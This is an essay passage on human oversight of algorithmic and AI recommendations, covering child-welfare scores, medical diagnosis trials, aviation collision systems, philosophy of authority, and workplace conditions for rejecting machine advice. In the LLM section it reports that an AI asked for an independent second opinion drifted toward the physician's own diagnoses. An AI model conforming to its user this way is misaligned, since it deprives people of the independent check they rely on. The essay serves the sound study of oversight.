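The most encouraging field evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people answering a child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the cases it rated most dangerous. The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so some of the scores were wrong.

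De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the staff did. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigations in the underrated group led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the others. Staff were about as likely to investigate the most dangerous cases when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right.

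Staff were worse at rejecting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all the cases the tool marked for investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Needing a supervisor's approval probably discouraged them from dismissing these cases, and an unnecessary investigation is also easier to defend than a missed one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still listen to the call and look up the family's records, which held the correct information. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool showed only a score. A list of reasons might have exposed the zeros, or might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

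The hotline and bail studies measured different things, so they don't show that hotline staff are better than bail judges at rejecting recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared broken scores with the scores that the same algorithm should have produced. They showed that people can notice when a tool is malfunctioning, but didn't test whether people beat it when it works. Angelova and colleagues tested people against a working algorithm. The same person could easily catch a tool's faults but make decisions worse when it works, which makes it harder to decide whether to let them reject its recommendations.

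*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) came closer to measuring the effect on children. In this randomised trial, child-protection teams in another American county could consult a risk score for some of 4,681 cases but not for others. Children in the cases with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more cases overall or simply choose those with the highest scores. The teams' notes suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, they had more time to discuss what it didn't cover, such as a recent change at home.

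Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate isn't experimental, because the law and practical problems ruled out a group in which the algorithm made the decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, describes a similar trial in Northampton County that randomised 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials are good evidence for giving staff a score, but weaker evidence for letting them reject it.

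### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what happens when a working system gradually fails. Their study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In it, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation for each recording. The experimenters told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

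The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who had realised that the AI was wrong on all of the last ten could have scored 100% on them by choosing the opposite of what it recommended. Participants still followed its recommendations about 42% of the time.

Most of the 48 people did not notice that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, 6 mentioned it, and 18 said they had noticed a change when asked directly.

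Half the participants had to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, a popular remedy for automation bias, on the theory that people who have already thought about a case are harder to sway. It didn't work. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout, but they often abandoned those answers. On the last ten recordings, their final diagnoses were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for the participants who saw the AI's recommendation first.

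Schlicker and colleagues have a plausible explanation. As the AI disagreed with them more often, the participants lost confidence in their own first answers faster than they lost trust in the AI, even though those first answers were no worse. If you believe that a colleague is right 96% of the time, it is sensible to assume that a disagreement is your fault. That assumption becomes less sensible after twenty disagreements, but the participants apparently never learned which answers were correct, so they couldn't tell who was wrong. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer doesn't help much if the AI mainly makes you doubt that opinion.

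The experiment was small and the collapse was unusually fast. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken. It therefore isn't clear how much of the final drop came from the bad advice alone. But the first answers in that block were not significantly less accurate, which suggests the mismatch didn't ruin the task.

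Participants using the AI never did better than both the AI alone and people working without it. On the first ten recordings, the AI was 90% accurate and participants scored 81%, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. In the next two blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than people working without it.

By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that laypeople and physicians both deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The best order may depend on how accurate people believe the AI and they themselves are, and participants in the heart-sound study had heard a very flattering accuracy figure for the AI.

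### Doctors with chatbots

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give reasons and answer questions, which might help doctors notice their mistakes. Early results were disappointing. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

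In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues wondered whether physicians hadn't known how to use the model. They set up a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case separately from the physician, then listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised both analyses. The seventy clinicians scored 75% without AI, 85% if the AI went first and 82% if it went second. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group with AI.

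A better design removed most of the gap, but the physicians still didn't do better than the AI. They also sometimes accepted advice they should have rejected. When the AI went second, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The AI that went second drifted towards the physician's view, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. Everett and colleagues found that its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of a sample of cases when it had already seen them, but in only 3% when it hadn't. A second opinion influenced by the first is little help to a doctor who wants to know whether they are wrong.

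Unlike those trials, the one reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was designed to test whether doctors could spot serious errors. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

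Physicians whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 85%, and those whose recommendations had them scored 73%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 91% and 76% of cases, respectively. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so nobody forced the bad advice on them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The flawed system was also wrong half the time, which is much worse than the real one. Still, a 20-hour course evidently didn't fully protect participants from bad advice.

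*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up, tested timely warnings for physicians. Seventy-two physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of the six cases. Half of them also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points.

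This seems more promising than telling doctors to be careful, because it shows them which recommendation to be careful about. It also means that the other models do some of the work of deciding what to reject. If those models tend to miss the same errors as ChatGPT, the light will be green when it should be red, and the doctor may be even less inclined to check the recommendation.

### Why being able to change the answer can backfire

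Organisations often let people adjust an algorithm's output because people won't use it otherwise. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants chose between using their own forecasts and using an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. They seemed to want some control, but the size of the changes they were allowed to make mattered surprisingly little.

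Sele and Chugunova (2024), however, found in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that letting people adjust recommendations made the final decisions worse. Participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another person. Some then had to accept the recommendation, while others could adjust it. The algorithm was again more popular when people could adjust it, but they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

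These findings are compatible because the studies compared adjustable recommendations with different alternatives. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could abandon the algorithm for their own worse forecasts, so anything that kept them using it was likely to help. Sele and Chugunova compared adjustable recommendations with ones that people had to follow. Letting people change the answer is therefore a good way to get them to use a system they would otherwise ignore, but a poor safeguard if they would have followed it anyway.

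One compromise is to let people make only small changes to a recommendation, which limits the harm from bad changes. This works for routine forecasts, but it would not have helped in Allegheny County, where staff sometimes had to ignore a score that was wrong by more than 12 points.

### Information, feedback and practice

The better judges and the hotline staff both used information that the algorithm lacked or had got wrong. Most laboratory experiments leave this information out. The heart-sound participants had a recording and a line or two about the patient, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see whether the patient is grey and sweating. Experiments like this may underestimate what people can contribute in practice.

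The weaker judges had the same reports as the better ones, and the hiring managers had interviews, so extra information isn't enough. People also have to know which facts are worth acting on, and a vivid fact can easily seem more important than it is. Before rejecting a recommendation, a person might usefully check whether they can name something specific that the system doesn't know, such as a wrong entry in the records. A general feeling that the applicant is a good person probably isn't a sufficient reason.

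Feedback should teach people which facts matter, but in many jobs people see the results of only some of their decisions. A judge who frees someone against the algorithm's advice may well hear about it if that person is arrested again. But when a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up to court, so the judge can keep making this kind of mistake for an entire career without knowing it. Similarly, hiring managers see how long the people they choose stay, but seldom learn what became of the green applicants they turned away.

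People may struggle to recognize an AI's errors even when they get clear feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive or barely sensitive to a medicine. The medicine worked equally well for all the patients, but the physicians struggled to learn that the labels were meaningless, even though they saw the outcome of each treatment.

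An employer can collect feedback that no individual would notice. Angelova and colleagues needed thousands of cases and statistical analysis to tell the good judges from the bad, and the judges presumably didn't know which group they were in. The researchers suggest learning from the most skilled people and, where that fails, constraining the least skilled, though it would be hard to tell nine judges out of ten to stop disagreeing with the algorithm.

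People also need to be able to do the task themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, that automation can take away the skill operators need to correct it. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But failures tend to be the hardest moments, and an operator who has spent months watching a machine has had little practice at the work. Operators get even less practice when the machine is more reliable.

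There is now some evidence of this in medicine. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports on a study of 1,443 screening procedures done without AI, some before the doctors began using AI regularly and some after. Their detection rate fell by about six percentage points. They were also doing more procedures by then, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. The study didn't test whether they had become worse at rejecting the AI's advice, but someone who finds fewer growths unaided will presumably also notice fewer of the ones the AI misses.

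De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same worry about the Allegheny hotline. The staff who caught the faulty scores had learned to read the records before there were any scores, and it isn't clear that people hired afterwards would do as well. Schlicker and colleagues point out that making people form their own view first might keep them in practice, though it didn't improve accuracy in their experiment. It takes longer, and for a while the results may be no better or even slightly worse, but a hospital may have to accept that if it wants its doctors to be able to reject an AI system's diagnosis in ten years' time.

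## Should people keep the freedom to reject when the machine decides better?

Most of the bail judges would have made better decisions by following the algorithm, and the same was probably true of many hiring managers. This may seem to imply that they should have been required to do so. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known argument of this kind, though about governments rather than machines.

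Raz wanted to explain how anyone could have a duty to put someone else's judgement before their own. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out Raz's answer as two conditions. The "normal justification thesis" requires that you act better on the reasons you already have by following the authority's directives than by judging those reasons yourself. The "independence condition" requires that acting well on the matter in question is more important than deciding for yourself.

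Raz thought that a directive that meets both conditions replaces your own weighing of the reasons it covers. He compared it to a court's verdict, after which the two sides can't argue the same case again. Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member shouldn't weigh the fun of a slide against the ban because, ideally, the board has already considered it. Counting it again would be like adjusting an AI system's recommendation for a test result the system has already used. The ban excludes only reasons within the board's remit, though, so a member could presumably still throw an inflatable to someone who was drowning.

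### Machines as authorities

Lange (2025) suggests in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems could count as "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning that they are much better placed than their users to reach the truth on some subject. "AI preemptionism" is the view that users should let such a system's answer replace their own reasons. The main argument for it is that if a system has reliably outperformed its users, mixing in their own opinions will tend to make the result worse.

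Suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and you answer them correctly 70% of the time. Assume also that your errors are independent of the system's, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. You will disagree in 32% of cases, and the system will be right in 89% of those. Rejecting its answer makes you more likely to be right only if your own evidence, taken alone, makes you more than 95% sure.

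A person who could judge perfectly when to overrule the machine would lose nothing by weighing all the evidence, and would usually still follow the machine. But someone who too easily feels 95% sure would do better to follow the machine without weighing the evidence. The case for binding people to the machine's decisions therefore depends on both how good the machine is and how badly people pick their exceptions.

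Lange rejects preemptionism. A machine may lack a fact that the user has, and its good record may lead the user to assume it has already accounted for that fact. Many AI systems also don't show the hesitation or self-contradiction that often accompanies bad advice from people. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained answer has little left to check the next answer against.

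He proposes that users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The better bail judges seem to have relied on the last of these, but the weaker judges might well have said the same about their own rejections. Lange's rule describes when it is rational to reject an answer, but people still have to apply it correctly. He also accepts that few current systems would easily meet his requirements for an authority.

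*Against Deference to Authority* makes a similar objection to Raz's account of the state. It argues that a habit of obeying, which people can break when there is good reason, probably leads to better outcomes than excluding their own reasons altogether. If so, the appeal to better outcomes that was meant to justify strict deference supports a looser kind instead.

Others deny that accuracy creates a duty to rely on the machine. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) adds that they lack judgement and responsibility, although it also notes that many people treat calculators as authorities. Calculators don't understand arithmetic, but that is no reason to do long division by hand. Similarly, a machine's lack of understanding seems a better reason to find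 out where it fails than to ignore it on tasks it does well.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues against Raz that someone doesn't gain authority over you just because obeying them would help you do what you have reason to do. Suppose your neighbour is brilliant with money, and you would be richer if you did whatever she told you. Ignoring her may be foolish, but it doesn't wrong her, and she has no right to give you orders. Similarly, a machine's accuracy may make it foolish to reject its recommendation without giving anyone the right to forbid you to reject it. That right would need a further justification, such as danger to other people.

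### Two aircraft that must do opposite things

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Each carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft from their radio signals. When two equipped aircraft are about to collide, the systems coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

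The air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS told it to climb and told the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's crew said that the system said "climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. The controller repeated the instruction and told them the Boeing was on their right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board both planes.

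The Tupolev's crew had to choose between obeying a machine and obeying a controller, and the international rules didn't make clear which came first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators criticised both that ambiguity and the Swiss air traffic control company. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* adds that the pilot's guide to TCAS described it as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority.

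American rules already put TCAS first, according to Albright's *Case Study: DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. He also describes a very similar case from January 2001, a year and a half earlier. Two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people missed each other by 35 feet after a trainee controller gave one an instruction that contradicted TCAS.

The German investigators found that the Überlingen collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS. It also would not have happened if both had done the opposite, because the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing climbed. Climbing was no safer in itself than descending, but the two aircraft needed to move in different directions.

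If each crew independently does the opposite of its instruction with probability ε, both aircraft move in the same direction with probability 2ε(1 − ε). At a refusal rate of 5%, both would climb or both would descend in 9.5% of encounters. A crew can't solve this by judging its own situation more carefully, because even an excellent reason to descend doesn't help if the other crew doesn't know about it and is descending too.

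In the earlier examples, the value of rejecting a recommendation depended on what was recommended and what the person did instead. Here it also depends on whether someone else is relying on that person to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument about the state, in which some ends are so urgent, and so dependent on central coordination, that people have a duty to comply with the institution that provides that coordination.

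Lange's rule would have been risky in the Tupolev's cockpit, because the crew could reasonably have regarded the controller as a comparably reliable authority who disagreed with TCAS, and so not deferred to TCAS. However, Lange is discussing what to believe, and two people can believe different things about an X-ray without endangering each other. Pilots need to know in advance which authority to follow, because they must coordinate their actions to avoid a collision.

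In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, changed its rules so that a TCAS instruction to climb or descend takes priority over the controller's. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators stressed in their final report of May 2004 that following such an instruction is the only response the system allows for.

Pilots may still refuse a TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority, for example, because TCAS tracks other aircraft and can't judge every other danger. But pilots shouldn't refuse just because they think they can see the other aircraft, since at night they may be looking at the wrong one.

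In most cases, the rule no longer allowed pilots to reject a TCAS instruction, but they still could, because they usually fly the manoeuvre themselves. Later versions of TCAS are better at reversing their instructions if one aircraft doesn't comply, so the designers evidently didn't assume that every pilot would obey.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Crews of the 737 MAX were allowed to override the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) but were not sufficiently able to do so. MCAS was ordinary flight-control software rather than AI, and it acted without making a recommendation. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS originally used only one at a time.

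That sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. The crew brought the nose back up more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing it down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

By the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines how to deal with the fault. The crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail surface by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

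Pilots could override MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor MCAS controlled and landed safely. But they had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and an override that depends on such help is a weak safeguard.

Raz's conditions help explain why this case differs from Überlingen. While its sensor was wrong, MCAS did not help the crew act on the reasons they had, above all their reason to avoid a crash. Raz also thought that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, and the Lion Air crew could not judge software they had never heard of. No second aircraft depended on their not overriding MCAS, either. The argument from coordination therefore does not support requiring pilots to obey every system that is usually right.

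Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time they indicate the nose is too high. The pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the controls, much as a driver can usually cancel automatic emergency braking.

### Running your own life

Raz's independence condition already allows people to decide some matters for themselves even when an authority would decide better. Placani notes that a yacht club's rule about water toys might fail the condition if deciding the matter was an important exercise of a member's autonomy. Marriage, religion and career fit that description far more easily than water toys do. Even if an AI system could predict which of two people you would be happier with, few of us would think you had a duty to marry that person.

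It is less clear how much worse an outcome people should accept for the sake of choosing. Placani thinks people may be unable to compare the value of choosing with the value of a better outcome, in which case they can't tell whether the independence condition is met. Some cases still seem easy. Choosing your own spouse is worth a great deal of risk, while choosing your own dose of blood thinner is probably worth very little. Many other cases, such as how to invest a pension, fall in between.

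The political philosopher Anna Stilz makes a related argument about governments, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She says people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their judgements and priorities, because otherwise they can find it hard to see themselves as directing their own lives. Someone whose software chose their job, flat and friends might have the same difficulty, even if all three were excellent. But software that knew the person well might reflect their priorities better than any government does, so this can't be the whole objection.

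In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked whether an AI that knew more than we do about the world and our preferences should make all our decisions. The psychologist Joshua Greene replied that people don't mind machines making decisions, as long as people choose which decisions the machines make. For example, nobody operating a walking robot wants to choose where it puts each foot. On this view, delegating a decision can be a way of running your own life. You could let an app plan every meal and remain free in the sense that matters, as long as you could stop using it.

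Greene also wondered how anyone could delegate one task to a very flexible machine without delegating everything. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, raise the further problem that a system's recommendations can change what people want. In their simulations, simple learners took advice from an AI, and the learners' values sometimes changed drastically even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Mitelut and his colleagues want AI systems to treat preserving human agency as a separate goal from giving people what they currently want.

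Real people are more complicated than those learners, and friends and advertisements also change what people want. Mitelut and colleagues concede that an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer and better for their well-being. Still, their worry weakens the idea that being able to stop is enough, because a person could always have the right to delete the app but gradually lose any inclination to do so.

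They also argue that AI systems will increasingly have to judge how much agency people are losing. This resembles the chess example of the boxed-in queen, where the machine also decides how much freedom its partner gets.

### When no option is best

All of this assumes the machine's answer is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices have no best option, and that these hard choices are the ones that people should be involved in.

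Suppose a man with early prostate cancer can have surgery or radiotherapy. His chances of survival are about the same with both, but the likely side effects differ, and he can't say that either treatment is better. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one should settle the matter. Yet if the hospital offered to send him home a day earlier after surgery, he would probably still be undecided. Chang calls options like these "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal.

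If neither treatment is better, more calculation won't identify a better one. Chang thinks the man has to commit himself to one of them, and that doing so gives him a new reason to prefer it. Nobody else can make that commitment for him.

In the veto formula, *L* and *G* are both zero for a hard choice. The patient can't wrongly reject the machine's recommendation, because the alternative is no worse. The machine can still rule out bad treatments and describe the good ones. But if it ranks surgery slightly higher and presents that as its recommendation, he may not realize that he has a choice to make.

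This argument may be limited, because one treatment might be better for him without his knowing it. Being very unsure how the two treatments will affect him would also keep him from changing his mind over a day in hospital, so his indecision doesn't prove that they are on a par. A better system might discover that he would mind one of the side effects far less.

He could also toss a coin and commit to the result. If that works, he could let the machine pick and commit to that too. So a hard choice may need a person's commitment even if the person doesn't make the choice. In practice, though, people probably find it easier to stay committed to a choice they made themselves, especially when the side effects begin.

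### A right to a human decision

Operators want to be free to reject a machine's recommendation, while the people a decision is about sometimes want a human to make it. In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looked for a general justification for such a right and found none. People already choose the data and design the software, so almost every machine decision involves some human contribution. For the right to mean anything, Huq argues, a person must exercise judgement after the machine has classified someone. But the heart-sound and mammogram experiments showed how easily the machine can mislead a person in that position.

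He considers accuracy first, and thinks machines will often make fewer errors than people on tasks either could do. In 2018, for example, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using software that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over the decisions found far fewer.

A person might also want to take part in the decision, whether or not it changes the result. American defendants' right to a lawyer seems to support this, but Huq thinks the right mostly protects their choice of who represents them. Another possibility is that the state owes each person individual consideration, rather than a judgement based on statistics about other people. Huq replies that human officials don't always have evidence about the individual either.

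Finally, human decisions might have wider benefits. For instance, requiring people to approve drone strikes could lead to fewer strikes. Huq accepts that this might justify a human role in particular cases, but thinks an individual right is a poor way to secure that role, because scattered individuals are unlikely to use it effectively against a powerful state or company.

Huq suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system shouldn't rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's usual standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions from either people or machines. Huq adds that machines might be better for people's dignity, because someone claiming welfare may find it less humiliating to explain their circumstances to software than to a disapproving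 official.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that start from how bad people are at making decisions. They say decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, since he would not use machines for decisions with an ethical element. But he objects because machines can't make those decisions well, so his objection would disappear if they learned to. His position would do little to reassure someone who thinks that only a human being should send another to prison.

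Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that whoever exercises power must have the proper authority and follow a fair process, as well as make the right decisions. Even if a company supplied a flawless sentencing program, nobody would have appointed the company to sentence people. This is a good reason for a public body to answer for the program, but perhaps not for a judge to reject individual recommendations.

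Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and wants the law to support human agency in other ways. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Her case suggests that people may most need a way to get such errors corrected, since a better-calibrated system would make them rarer but not eliminate them.

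### Your own affairs and other people's

A patient who refuses the treatment an AI system recommends is deciding about their own body, while a doctor who refuses to offer it is deciding about someone else's. This difference matters for the independence condition, which is met only when it is more important for the person under the authority to act well than to decide for themselves. Deciding for themselves is often more important for the patient. It hardly ever is for a benefits officer assessing a stranger's claim, because the officer's own life isn't at stake. Raz's argument for deferring to a reliable machine therefore applies much more strongly to officials and professionals than to people managing their own affairs.

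Chang's argument also works better for a patient choosing a treatment than for an official deciding a claim. If two treatments are on a par, the doctor can't make the patient's commitment for him. But if two officials commit to different answers in the same kind of case, one claimant gets the money and another doesn't, for no reason that either could accept. It seems fairer to make that choice once, as public policy.

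Professionals can still have good reasons to reject a recommendation. They may have information that the machine lacks. They may also refuse for reasons of conscience, although this usually entitles them to step aside rather than impose another answer. For example, a doctor who won't perform an operation can let a colleague do it.

A professional's freedom to reject a recommendation can also come partly from the client's freedom. Huq's point about lawyers applies to doctors too, since one patient might deliberately choose a doctor who trusts their own judgement over the software's, while another might choose one who always follows it. But defendants don't choose their judges, and claimants don't choose their benefits officers. A law may entitle these officials to override the system, but it needs a justification other than the officials' autonomy.

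One such reason is that officials who can refuse make it harder for a government to do something terrible, since a machine would simply carry out the policy. Huq recognises the value of letting officials second-guess those in power, but points out that other institutions can provide a similar check. If those institutions stop working, though, an official's refusal may be the only check left, so it seems unwise to give it up merely because the machine is more accurate in ordinary times.

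Many decisions affect both the person making them and other people. A driver alone in a car should be free to take the scenic route for no reason, but not to drive past a school at 90 mph. Parents may care more than anyone about choosing well for their children, but the children have to live with the result. The Tupolev's crew had every reason to choose carefully because they were risking their own lives too, but that gave them no special claim to choose for their passengers or for the two pilots in the Boeing.

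## What makes permission to reject usable in practice?

A single sentence in a law or contract can give a benefits officer or a nurse the right to reject an AI system's recommendation. Enabling them to use that right is harder, and depends a great deal on how their employer runs the workplace.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

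- Epistemic access: they know enough about the system, the situation and the likely effects of stepping in.
- Self-control: they can direct their own attention and actions.
- Causal power: they can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- Fitting intentions: they want to do what the role requires.

How much knowledge or power a person needs varies by job, but someone who entirely lacks one of the four conditions can't make up for it with the others. So if 90% of an office's staff meet each condition, and failing one is unrelated to failing another, only about 66% meet all four.

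Two further conditions, time and protection from punishment, arguably fall under the original four. Someone with three seconds to decide can't learn much, and someone who expects a reprimand may stop wanting to object. But both conditions are worth listing separately because an employer can take either away without changing the software.

### How each condition fails

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collected examples of failures in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Several come from public offices where someone was formally responsible for checking the automated system.

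In Spain's Basque Country, police and judges use a scoring tool to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly had too little training to interpret the scores and didn't know how much weight to give them, and some just followed them.

Explaining an AI system's recommendations can make people's decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. A simple explanation can make people feel they understand a recommendation without helping them see that it is wrong.

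The Uber operator in Tempe, who could have braked but was watching a video, lacked self-control in this sense. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving overseers a stimulating task and some autonomy. This is sensible but difficult to arrange when the task is to watch a machine that rarely fails. For some social media moderators, the work is instead too eventful, because they review violence and child abuse that software has flagged, often without mental health support.

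In 2020, when the pandemic had stopped school exams, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers expected. The teachers knew the students best but couldn't reject the algorithm's grades, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Following protests, the government abandoned the algorithm four days after the A-level results came out, so the grades could be rejected only for everyone at once and after the harm had started.

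Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is a case of unsuitable intentions. It compared tax records with the income people had reported when claiming benefits, and issued debt notices where the two didn't match. It often spread a year's earnings evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing.

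A careful clerk could have spotted this, but according to the EDPS, many employees processed notices without proper review because managers' targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The clerks may well have been conscientious, but they were working to the wrong targets.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre, which the EDPS also describes, suggests that this is common. Of the 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals who took part, some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer who wants staff to protect applicants therefore has to tell them to, and presumably has to stop rewarding them for conflicting goals.

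People need enough time to judge a recommendation before they can decide whether to reject it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. The system used simple matching rather than AI, and Cigna disputed the report's account of it. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors weren't deciding whether the software was right.

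### What a small penalty does

The effect of a penalty is easy to underestimate. In the earlier veto formula, *G* was the gain from rejecting a wrong recommendation and *L* the loss from rejecting a right one. Let *w* be the probability, in a clerk's judgement, that this recommendation is wrong. Rejecting it is worthwhile if *wG* is more than (1 − *w*)*L*. If the clerk also expects a personal cost *k* for every rejection, they will reject it only if

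*wG* > (1 − *w*)*L* + *k*.

When *G* and *L* are both 1 and there is no penalty, the clerk should reject any recommendation that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. A penalty of 0.6 raises that threshold to 80%. With a penalty of 1, the clerk never rejects anything, even when certain that the machine is wrong. This assumes that the clerk cares about a stranger's loss as much as their own, so a much smaller penalty would stop most people from rejecting anything.

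Extra steps can discourage people from rejecting a recommendation, even without a formal punishment. They might have to fill in a form or, as at the Allegheny County hotline, get a supervisor's approval. Requiring a reason for each rejection may be a good idea, since it makes people think about whether they have one. But if accepting requires no reason, the requirement also makes people more likely to accept the recommendation whenever the decision is close.

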